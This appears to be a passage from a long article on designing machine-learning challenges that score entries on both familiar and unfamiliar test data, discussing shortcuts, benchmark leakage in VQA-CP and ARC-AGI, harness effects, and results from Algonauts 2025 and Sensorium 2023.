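These experiments complicate the second premise. An advantage that comes from sampling luck disappears on fresh clips. But a lucky training run can produce a model that actually works better in the new region, and that model will keep its advantage on fresh clips from there, though the team might not get another like it by training again.

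A conservation group that plans to install the winning model can use it even if its result came from a lucky random seed. But a host who wants to recommend a method to others needs to retrain each leading entry several times with new seeds, as McCoy and colleagues advise for comparisons between types of model.

Suppose the host retrains B four times. Each new model scores about 82% on the similar clips, and in the new region they score 68%, 70%, 71% and 69%. The new-region scores average 69.5%, almost exactly what the trend predicts, so B's method is ordinary and the original model was an unusually good result of it. The host should leave the original 77% out of the average, because that high score was the reason for retraining B.

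Differences between runs can also be partly sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small language task. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error rate was only 0.21, so most of its apparently good runs just happened to suit that test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the differences between its runs were real. Both results concern similar data. A host can make the same check on dissimilar data by scoring several runs on two separate sets of clips from the new region. If the same runs do well on both sets, the differences are probably real.

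Retraining requires the team's code and training data, so a host who collects only predictions cannot do it. It also takes a lot of computation, so the host may have to retrain only the top few entries. The host should state in the rules beforehand whether the prize goes to the best single model or to the best average over several runs.

### When a better similar score means a worse dissimilar one

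The third premise, about shortcuts, is easiest to examine with an entry that mixes two strategies. It answers from the background noise in a share *w* of the clips and from the call in the rest. The call leads to the right answer 80% of the time in both regions. The background does so 90% of the time at the familiar stations and 50% of the time in the new region. As percentages, the entry's scores are

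$$\text{acc}_{\text{similar}} = 80 + 10w, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{dissimilar}} = 80 - 30w$$

As *w* goes from 0 to 1, the similar score rises from 80% to 90% while the dissimilar score falls from 80% to 50%. If entries differed only in *w*, the host's plot of one score against the other would be a downward-sloping line, and the entry that scored highest on similar clips would score lowest in the new region.

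Teney and colleagues' *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* finds this pattern in real data. Its main example is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which a model detects tumour tissue on microscope slides and the dissimilar slides come from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues had already found no clear trend between the two scores on this dataset. Models with 95% accuracy on similar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's slides.

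Teney and colleagues looked more closely:

1. They took ten networks, identical except for the random seed in their original training, and kept everything but the last layer fixed.
2. They retrained each last layer from ten random starts, for between one and ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 models.
3. They also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of a group to rely on different features.

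Among the models built on any one network, longer training usually raised the similar score slightly and lowered the dissimilar score. The groups of 24 covered a wider range, and in them the dissimilar score clearly rose with the similar score up to a point and then fell. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling pattern disappeared. They think earlier studies missed it for this reason. They found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five further datasets, but say it is hard to estimate how common such relations are.

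A challenge can miss an inverse relation between the two scores in the same way. If every team tunes its model for the highest score on similar data, no one submits a model that gives up a little accuracy there to gain more on dissimilar data. This is another reason to tell teams in advance that the dissimilar data count.

Teney and colleagues build on earlier work to describe five patterns that a plot of the two scores can show. The last column adds what each pattern would mean for the host of a challenge.

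| Pattern across entries | Likely cause | Consequence for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild change of conditions | Similar scores already give nearly the right order |
| Vertical line | Many solutions fit the similar data equally well | Only the dissimilar scores separate the entries |
| Flat line at a low level | Change too severe for any entry | The dissimilar scores cannot identify a winner |
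| No clear pattern | Many solutions, and a task that is hard to learn | Neither score can stand in for the other |
| Falling line | Patterns that help on similar data and mislead elsewhere | The host must choose which conditions matter more |

A falling line can have causes other than shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative. A host whose training labels come from volunteers should therefore check those labels before attributing a downward trend to a shortcut.

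### Shortcuts that survive in the new data

A rising line can still come from a shortcut. Suppose that in the second region the background leads to the right answer 85% of the time, perhaps because the bird lives near streams there too, which would make the third premise false. The mixed entry's dissimilar score is now 80 + 5*w*, so both scores rise as it relies more on the background. The host would see a rising trend, and an entry that ignored the bird would win with 90% on the similar data and 85% on the dissimilar data.

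Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many widely used benchmarks have this defect. They derive conditions under which dissimilar data can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that a strong rising trend should not appear when those conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives one such condition, which is that the link between the shortcut and the answer must reverse or become much weaker in the dissimilar data. For the mixed entry, the background must indicate the correct answer less often than the call does.

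A sensible choice of dissimilar data could still fail this condition. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for recognising collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. X-rays from a second hospital would differ in many ways, but treated patients there would have chest tubes too. To expose the shortcut, a host would need X-rays taken before treatment.

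Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from the popular collections WILDS and DomainBed and found that most of the leading ones show the rising trend. According to Stanford HAI, they also examined two million comments from news sites and found that misleading correlations are also a concern in language data. In a later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they suggest looking for events that changed conditions naturally, such as a pandemic.

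However, a rising trend does not prove that a test set is useless, because it would also appear if no entry relied on a harmful shortcut, or if entries differed much more in general skill than in their use of shortcuts. The host cannot tell from the trend alone which explanation is right, but can check directly by building a model that uses only the suspected shortcut, such as a station recogniser, and scoring it on the dissimilar clips. If the model does well, the host cannot use those clips to detect entries that rely on the same shortcut. This check covers only shortcuts the host has thought of.

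An overall trend can also hide groups of examples on which better entries do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches the dissimilar data for such groups. In some benchmarks, they found a group that contained more than half of the dissimilar examples. Correlations between the two scores were as low as −0.9 within these groups, although the scores tended to rise together across the full datasets. In a chest X-ray task, models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

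A host could use the same method after a challenge, but a search through thousands of clips for a group on which good entries do badly may find one by chance. The host should therefore run the search with half of the entries and check whether the pattern also holds for the other half. If the clips have something recognisable in common, such as heavy rain, the pattern is more likely to be real.

### Harder clips or unfamiliar ones

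A low score on dissimilar data is also ambiguous, because the clips may simply be harder, like the faint calls in the earlier example. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) uses a model's output to measure how confusing each image is. Dissimilar test sets had more confusing images than similar ones, and this accounted for much of the fall in accuracy. But the measure depends on what the model learned from its training data, so an image may count as confusing because it is unfamiliar rather than intrinsically hard.

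A reference model trained in the new region can separate the two. Suppose the host takes A's method and trains it on labelled clips from the second region, using as many clips as in the original training set and none from the test set. The new model scores 78% on the dissimilar test clips. A's gap of 13 points then splits into two parts:

$$84 - 71 = \underbrace{(84 - 78)}_{\text{harder clips}} + \underbrace{(78 - 71)}_{\text{unfamiliar conditions}}$$

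Even with local training data, the method does six points worse in the second region than in the first. The other seven points of the drop come from training elsewhere. B scores 77%, within a point of the locally trained model, without any released clips from the region. The reference model needs many extra labels, though. If the host trains it on only a few hundred clips, it will score too low and make the new region look harder than it is.

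A human baseline takes less work. If experienced birdwatchers label 95% of the similar clips and 94% of the dissimilar ones correctly, the dissimilar clips contain enough information for a good entry to do equally well on both. Taori and colleagues relied on this kind of evidence for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which people do about as well as on the original.

The two baselines can give different results, because clips may be harder for current models without being harder for people. Miller and colleagues took models trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt versions. The models' training did not favour the original test set. They still lost accuracy on the rebuilt sets, but less than ordinary CIFAR-10 models did. Miller and colleagues infer that the usual drop comes partly from training on the original data and partly from images that are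 harder for current methods. People did about equally well on the original and rebuilt sets, so a host with only the human baseline would have attributed the whole drop to a failure to generalise.

When used to choose a winner, the off-trend advantage accounts for difficulty that affects all entries alike, because harder clips lower the trend. It does not account for entries' different strengths. B might be above the trend because it is especially good at faint calls and the second region has more of them. The host can check this by comparing A and B on the faint clips from the familiar stations. If B clearly leads there too, it is still the better choice for the second region, but the host should not expect the same lead in a third region where most calls are loud.

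## When entrants learn what the dissimilar data look like

All these ways of reading the two scores assume that the entrants did not prepare for the new region. If they did, two high scores are much weaker evidence. Suppose that entrants find out enough about the region to add a second shortcut that works there, and half of the shortcut entries reach 75%, instead of the 5% in the earlier calculation. The chance that an entry with two high scores has learned the call falls from 92% to

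$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.50} \approx 0.55$$

Entrants can learn a lot about test data they have never seen. Hosts often publish the rules they used to build the test set, and entrants can compare scores from repeated submissions to see which changes to a model help. For some tasks, a team can also generate so many practice examples that few conditions remain unfamiliar.

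### A reversal that entrants could exploit

Suppose the host wants to defeat the station recogniser, which answers yes at the ten stations where the bird is common and no at the other ten. The host picks test clips from the same 20 stations but swaps the frequencies, so that the bird calls in 10% of the clips from the first ten and 90% of the clips from the other ten. The recogniser's score falls from 90% to 10%. The team can infer the swap from a score so far below guessing, then reverse the recogniser's answers and score 90% without detecting a single call. The Ladder would not prevent this, because it conceals only small improvements. If the host had set every station's frequency to 50%, reversing the answers would have gained nothing.

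*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that VQA-CP, the benchmark of questions about images, has this weakness. Its makers started from an ordinary dataset, VQA v2, in which a model can often guess the answer from the first words of the question. For example, the answer is usually yes when a question asks whether a certain thing is in the image. The makers sorted the questions into 65 types by their first words, grouped them by type and answer, and randomly assigned each group to the training set or the test set. As a result, the answer frequencies for each question type in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test.

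Teney and colleagues criticise three practices in the research that used VQA-CP:

1. Most methods relied on the way the makers had built the test set. Some used the question types directly, and others steered the model away from any answer that the question alone suggested.
2. Many researchers tuned their models on the dissimilar test set, because VQA-CP had no official separate data for that purpose.
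3. Researchers usually measured performance on similar data with a second copy of the model, which they had retrained on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has little to reverse.

To show how much these practices could inflate a score, Teney and colleagues built methods that were useless by design. One looks up how often each answer occurred in training for a given question type, then picks answers at random with the inverse of those frequencies. If a share *p* of the training answers is yes and the test reverses the shares exactly, the method answers yes with probability 1 − *p*, and its expected accuracy is

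$$\text{acc}_{\text{dissimilar}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{similar}} = 2p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.9, the method would score 82% on the dissimilar questions and 18% on the similar ones. The real frequencies are less regular, but the method still beat the best published result on yes/no questions, which was 73%. It used only the first words of each question and ignored the image.

| Method | Similar data, yes/no questions | Dissimilar data, yes/no questions | Dissimilar data, open questions |
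|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers at training frequencies | 70% | 26% | 3% |
| Random answers at inverse frequencies | 55% | 83% | 0% |
| Standard trained model | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Standard model, with its first choice always struck out | 44% | 82% | 22% |
| Standard model, with a penalty for answering correctly when shown the wrong image | 64% | 84% | 44% |

The last method shows how a team can exploit the reversal without intending to. During training, it pairs each question with a random image and penalises the model for favouring the correct answer, since nothing in the image supports it. When Teney and colleagues chose the strength of this penalty using the dissimilar test score, as other researchers had done, the overall score rose to 55%, above the best published result of 52%. Most of the gain came from yes/no and number questions. With a weaker penalty, accuracy on open questions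 rose by two points on dissimilar data and fell by about two on similar data, so generalisation may have improved, but by much less than the overall score suggests.

The third practice, retraining on VQA v2 before testing on similar data, hid how much accuracy was lost. On similar questions set aside from VQA-CP's own training data, the method with the stronger penalty was 10 points less accurate overall than the standard model. After retraining on VQA v2, it was less than three points behind. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, with 8,000 VQA-CP training questions set aside for the similar test. They also recommend concentrating on the open questions, which are hard to guess. For new benchmarks, they suggest several kinds and degrees of change, because a trick that exploits one reversal is unlikely to work on all of them.

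### Practice puzzles by the million

VQA-CP's construction rule was public, but the ARC-AGI puzzles show how a hidden test can become familiar even when its contents stay secret. François Chollet introduced the first series in 2019 to test whether a program can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs challenges based on the puzzles.

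Repeated scoring was an early concern because the first private set had only 100 puzzles and the hosts returned thousands of scores on it. In 2024 alone, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). A score near 50% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of five points, so sampling luck could change it substantially.

The foundation came to see generated practice puzzles as a larger problem. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), it describes how a developer could prepare a model:

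1. Ask a model to write new puzzles of the same kind.
2. Have the model solve them, and check the solutions with a program.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeat.

This loop can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones, most of them will resemble something in the generated set, and the model will need to do little more than interpolate. Such a model can solve new grid puzzles, but its score is poor evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

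The foundation believes that this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. Its main evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained which number stood for which colour. Yet the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This strongly suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. The public puzzles use the same colour numbering, so the test does not show that private puzzles had leaked. It also does not show how much the familiarity raised the score.

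In response, the foundation made the private part of its next benchmark unlike the public part. ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation released 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 back. It uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and reserves the other 55, the fully private set, for its prize challenge. The private games use a wider range of mechanics and have limited overlap with the public ones.

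The designers also had a practical test of whether two games were different enough. They considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The test is lenient because, when the separate solutions are equally long, the shared program must be no longer than either of them for the games to fail. Two games could therefore share many mechanics and still pass.

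### One model, four scores

ARC-AGI-3 is scored by comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from human testers:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions by the model}}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and a cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. The final score is an average over all the games, with more weight on later levels. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had four very different scores:

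| Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official setup | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| Official setup | Public | 13.33% |
| OpenAI's setup | Public | 38.3% |
| Schema | Public | 95.35% |

The first two scores differ by 5.6 points. Greater difficulty could explain the whole gap, because the foundation designed the private games to be harder as well as different. Chance is another possible cause, since there are only 25 public games and one more perfect game adds four points to the public score. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how far the model failed to generalise.

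It is unclear which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the private games as significantly more difficult for both people and AI. But ARC Prize states in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, and that it expects semi-private scores to be higher. If the policy is right, difficulty cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, and prior exposure becomes a more likely explanation. Average human scores on both sets, calculated with the same formula, would help settle the question. OpenAI estimates that the human average on the public games is 48%, which is well below 100% because the baseline comes from better-than-average testers.

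The much larger differences in the table come from the harness, the software around a model that determines its input, memory and tools. Schema is a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with two Claude models, in both cases on the public games only. They reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score, which favours lucky runs. The larger problem is that anyone can study the public games. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human games.

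The foundation argues that specially built harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. It asked researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness carried over to one unseen game but not the other, which supports a weaker conclusion than the foundation's.

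*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) objects to the official setup. It explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

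These two settings contain no information about the games, so they cannot be a way of preparing for them, though a harness might be if its makers have played the public games. The foundation uses a plain, uniform setup because it wants to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. OpenAI uses its own setup because customers use the model that way. Both setups are sensible, but they measure different things, and comparing public and private scores is meaningful only if the setup stays the same.

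By September 2026, ARC Prize was reporting results with both a standard harness and one that uses the developer's own memory features. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that the new model, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 98.6% with the memory features. These games differ from the public ones by design, so the results are much better evidence of transfer than any public score. They do not rule out that OpenAI trained the model on many similar games, and outsiders cannot inspect its training data to check.

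In 2025, the best entry solved 24% of the private grid puzzles in the second series, ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the results of 4 December 2026, the best entry solved 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 challenge with 72.56%. ARC Prize considers the public and private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles closely matched in difficulty, and nothing in their design makes them different in kind, so the 91.25% is mainly evidence of success on new puzzles of a familiar type. The ARC-AGI-3 score, by contrast, comes from games unlike the public ones. By the middle of the year, one entrant had found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results (ARC Prize, 2026), as a host would expect if the two sets really differ.

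Tufa Labs' result is also relevant to the dispute over harnesses. Its leading entry in June used a small open model that wrote and ran code to analyse each game, much like the harness in the foundation's experiment. If the final entry worked similarly, a harness of this kind can succeed on games its makers have never seen.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to allow few submissions, as the Algonauts hosts did. A cap makes it harder to tune an entry to individual test examples, but it offers little protection against a discovery like the swapped stations, which a team can make from a single score. A host should therefore return no scores on the conditions that decide the prize until the challenge is over. Teams then cannot notice simple mistakes, such as a file in the wrong format, but the host can catch most of these by offering trial runs on similar data.

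In a code competition, where the host runs the entrants' programs, no team can label the test inputs by hand or work out where they came from. ARC Prize reviews the code of outside submissions before running them, to make sure they do not record sensitive information or contact unknown services. This defence does not work for a commercial model that runs only on its developer's computers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send the games to the developer, which must agree not to keep them. ARC Prize also blocks web search, because a search query could reveal a puzzle. It accepts that some leakage is possible, so the most widely reported scores come from the less secure of its two private sets.

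ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. The gap would also narrow if models became better at generalising, or if scores on both sets approached 100%. A narrowing gap is therefore a reason to test the model on new games, but is not enough to show a leak.

If the host cannot run the entries, it can release the unlabelled test inputs at the last moment and give teams too little time to collect matching data or train on generated examples before they return predictions. The window also has to be short compared with the time needed to label the inputs by hand. If each birdsong clip lasts ten seconds, one person can listen to all 1,000 dissimilar clips in under three hours. The host could hide them among 99,000 other clips that it does not score, which would raise the listening time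 to about 278 hours. Even then, a team could adapt its model to the sound of the new region, and the host cannot use the clips as a secret test again after releasing them.

The most reliable defence is to prepare several reserve sets and use each one once. The host should draw them from different regions, because what entrants learn from one set helps them with the next only if the sets share the same conditions. Splitting the data makes each score less precise; dividing 1,000 independent clips into four sets of 250, for example, doubles the standard error. Scores from different years are also no longer comparable, because one set may be harder than another. The host can reduce this problem by running a few old entries on each new set.

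Reserve sets are also expensive to make. The ARC Prize Foundation, which aims to release a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, tested 414 candidate games to get the 135 in ARC-AGI-3. It recruited 486 people to play them and paid each $115 to $140 for a session, so the fees alone probably came to more than $55,000.

Secrecy also makes results harder for others to check. Outsiders cannot look for faulty examples in a private set, resolve the foundation's contradictory statements about which games are harder, or repeat a test. The foundation publishes the score from a single run of each commercial model, so readers cannot tell how much a score would vary between runs.

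A host can recover some openness by requiring entrants to share their methods. According to its competition page, ARC Prize requires this of anyone competing on its private data, and the winning entries of 2026 are open source. Anyone who doubts that the 91.25% entry can handle unfamiliar puzzles can write some and run it on them. The host can also publish each reserve set after its single use, so that others can examine the labels and rerun the entries. Before the challenge opens, it can post a digital fingerprint of the set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. Entrants can then confirm afterwards that the host did not change the test after seeing their work.

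## What happened in challenges that used both kinds of data

The hosts of Algonauts 2025, a challenge on predicting brain activity, used some of these defences. They kept the films used for the final ranking secret until the last week, capped submissions, and required the top three teams to publish their code. Two earlier challenges also tested entries on both kinds of data: Sensorium 2023, on vision in mice, and the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020. Scores were much worse on the dissimilar data in all three. The Deepfake Detection Challenge is the only one whose published results show that the dissimilar data changed the order of the top entries, and the metric may have contributed as much to that change as the data did.

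### Algonauts 2025

Four people watched almost 80 hours of film and television in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The recordings give one value every 1.49 seconds for each of 1,000 brain areas. The hosts released 65 hours of recordings for training, with 55 from the first six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and ten from three feature films and a BBC nature documentary.

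The similar test data were ten hours from the seventh season of *Friends*. Teams could submit predictions for them as often as they liked over six months. The dissimilar data were two hours from six other films and programmes, which the hosts revealed at the start of the final week. Each team could then make up to ten submissions, and the scores on the dissimilar data alone decided the prize.

The score was a correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and recorded activity rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. If *r* is the correlation for person *s*, film *m* and brain area *p*, then

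$$\text{dissimilar score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{6}\sum_{m}\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{p} r_{smp}$$

Each film therefore had equal weight, whatever its length.

A team at Meta built the winning entry, TRIBE. It passes the picture, sound and transcript through three pretrained models and combines their outputs in a neural network that predicts the brain activity (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, *TRIBE*, 2025). Its score fell from 0.3195 on the sitcom to 0.2146 on the six films.

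| Test material | Kind | TRIBE's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | Sitcom, similar data | 0.320 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | Crime film | 0.260 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | Animated film | 0.245 |
| *Passe-Partout* | Children's series | 0.232 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | Animated film | 0.192 |
| *Planet Earth* | Wildlife documentary | 0.189 |
| *The Pawnshop* | Silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.169 |

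The films that look least like the training data did not always get the lowest scores. TRIBE did better on *Princess Mononoke* than on *Planet Earth*, even though its training data included another BBC nature documentary and no animated films. The ranking also differed between viewers. For the first viewer, *Planet Earth* had the lowest score of the six films (0.148), and the Chaplin film had a fairly good score (0.225). For the second, the Chaplin film had the lowest score (0.129), and *Planet Earth* reached 0.203.

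Some of the fall may have nothing to do with generalisation. Brain recordings are noisy, and even a perfect model cannot predict the noise. d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation from two films that each person had watched twice, because only the part of a response driven by the film repeats across viewings. On average, TRIBE's correlation was 54% of this limit. The limit could well be lower for the six films, because a silent film, for example, gives the parts of the brain that process speech little to respond to.

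Gifford and colleagues report that the hosts' baseline, a simple linear model, scored 0.20 on the sitcom and 0.09 on the films. Its gap of 0.11 is almost the same as TRIBE's gap of 0.105, but TRIBE kept 67% of its score and the baseline only 45%. If noise explained all of TRIBE's fall by making the highest achievable score a third lower for the films, the baseline should have dropped to about 0.13. It dropped to 0.09, so it probably lost some accuracy for a reason that did not affect TRIBE. TRIBE scored 2.4 times as high as the baseline on the films, compared with 1.6 times on the sitcom, which is the best evidence that its advantage was not confined to *Friends*.

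### How secure the Algonauts ranking was

TRIBE led the runner-up by 0.005, while only about 0.001 separated second place from fourth. The table gives the top five teams' scores on the six films for each of the four people.

| Team | Average | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 0.2146 | 0.2381 | 0.2105 | 0.2377 | 0.1720 |
| NCG | 0.2096 | 0.2353 | 0.2046 | 0.2268 | 0.1718 |
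| SDA | 0.2094 | 0.2233 | 0.2072 | 0.2271 | 0.1798 |
| MedARC | 0.2085 | 0.2295 | 0.2003 | 0.2300 | 0.1743 |
| CVIU-UARK | 0.2055 | 0.2306 | 0.2010 | 0.2240 | 0.1662 |

TRIBE came first for persons 1, 2 and 3 and third for the remaining person. NCG was second for person 1, SDA for person 2, and MedARC for person 3. If the four people are treated as a sample, the standard error is 0.0023 for TRIBE's lead over NCG and 0.0042 for NCG's lead of 0.0002 over SDA. The order from second to fourth could easily have been different with four other people.

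Scotti and Tripathy (2025), who are members of MedARC, write in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that their team would have scored 0.2117 and taken second place with one more hour to finish. They also mention a late entry that scored 0.2125, which they credit to SDA in one passage and to NCG in another. Neither entry would have beaten TRIBE.

The hosts updated the leaderboard after every submission in the final week, so teams could compare up to ten versions of their entry on the films that decided the prize. Luck inflates the best of ten scores only slightly when the versions make similar errors, but even a small effect can reorder teams whose scores differ by only 0.001. The hosts could have avoided the problem by scoring three of the six films during the week and the other three after it.

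Scotti and Tripathy argue that the design of the models hardly mattered. MedARC came fourth with nothing but linear operations, just behind much more complicated networks. They think the difference lay in ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of many models, and that TRIBE won because it did this best. TRIBE averaged 1,000 models. For each brain area, the weight of model *k* depended on its validation score *v*ₖ, its correlation on recordings that the team had held back:

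$$w_k = \frac{e^{v_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.3$$

With this value of *T*, a model whose correlation is 0.03 higher than another's gets only about 10% more weight. Unless the models' correlations differed widely, the result was close to a plain average, so the number and variety of the models probably mattered more than the weighting.

Ensembling could account for a lead of this size. *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)* (Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf, 2025) reports that averaging 100 models improved the SDA team's score by about 2%. On a score of 0.21, that is 0.004, nearly all of TRIBE's lead. TRIBE may therefore have been the best entry without having the best way of learning from the data. Scoring a single model from each team on the six films would help settle this.

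### What the sitcom alone would have rewarded

d'Ascoli and colleagues compare the teams only on the dissimilar films, so their results do not show whether TRIBE would also have won on the sitcom. Many teams never appeared in the final ranking. There were about 260 teams in the challenge, but Scholz, Bagga and colleagues (2025), in *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks*, count only 27 submissions in the final phase, where their own came tenth.

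A small experiment by Scholz and colleagues also shows how a contest on the sitcom alone could have misled teams. They further trained a language model on the scripts of the first five seasons of *Friends*, then used its internal activity to predict the first person's brain responses. The correlation rose from 0.162 to 0.165 on the sixth season but fell from 0.148 to 0.142 on *Hidden Figures*, a feature film left out of training. The differences are small and come from one person. Scholz and colleagues dropped the change, which a team looking only at sitcom scores would have kept.

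Eren and colleagues prepared for unknown films by testing their models on each of the four released films in turn, after leaving that film out of training. Their final ensemble scored an average of 0.270 in these tests but only 0.209 on the six films in the challenge, presumably because the released films were less unusual than the secret ones. The tests were still useful for choosing between models, and the entry that the team chose this way came third.

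After the challenge, the hosts reopened the leaderboard for the six films with no limit on submissions. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 the team's entry led with 0.2551, which was 0.041 above TRIBE's winning score and 0.0018 above second place. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than TRIBE's result, because entrants now know the films and can tune their entries to the scores. The paper has better evidence for one part of the method, which weights models separately for each of seven brain networks. On other films for which the team had brain recordings, this beat equal weighting in all 16 combinations of person and film.

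### Sensorium 2023

In Sensorium 2023, entrants predicted the activity of thousands of individual neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were watching videos. *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition* (Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from ten mice, five of which the hosts used for scoring. For each of these five, teams could train on an hour of responses to natural films. The similar test data used other natural films, and the dissimilar data used moving stripes, drifting noise, flashing dots, fields of moving dots, and still photographs.

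The hosts ran a separate track, with its own winner, for each kind of test data. In both, an entry had to beat an averaged ensemble of 14 baseline models to be eligible to win. The hosts set this rule because they wanted to reward new ideas, not ensembles of the baseline. All 22 teams entered the track with natural films, but only five entered the other one.

DwiseNeuro won both tracks. The table lists its scores with those of the next two teams, the hosts' three baselines, and some later OmniMouse models. The last column gives the off-trend advantage relative to a straight line through the other five models from 2023.

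| Model | Similar | Dissimilar | Off-trend advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwiseNeuro (first) | 0.291 | 0.221 | +0.012 |
| Dynamic-V1FM (second) | 0.265 | 0.183 | −0.006 |
| ViV1T (third) | 0.243 | 0.178 | +0.006 |
| Average of 14 baseline models | 0.197 | 0.129 | −0.007 |
| Factorised baseline | 0.164 | 0.121 | +0.011 |
| GRU baseline | 0.106 | 0.059 | −0.005 |
| OmniMouse, one small model | 0.288 | 0.256 | +0.049 |
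| OmniMouse, average of five small models | 0.332 | 0.296 | +0.055 |
| OmniMouse, one large pretrained model | 0.313 | 0.274 | +0.048 |

The six models from 2023 rank in the same order on both kinds of data. Turishcheva and colleagues note that DwiseNeuro's lead over the runner-up seemed larger on the dissimilar data, at 0.038 compared with 0.026 on the similar data. But DwiseNeuro exceeded the trend across models by about as much as one of the baselines did, so that extra advantage could be ordinary scatter. It was the best model on both kinds of data mainly because it was more accurate in general. The dissimilar data confirmed the winner but added little to what the natural films had already shown.

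In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained the small version of their model on the challenge data. A single small model scored 0.035 above DwiseNeuro on the dissimilar data but slightly below it on natural films, so a host with only natural films would have called the two equal. DwiseNeuro's result comes from an ensemble, so the comparison favours the older model, if anything.

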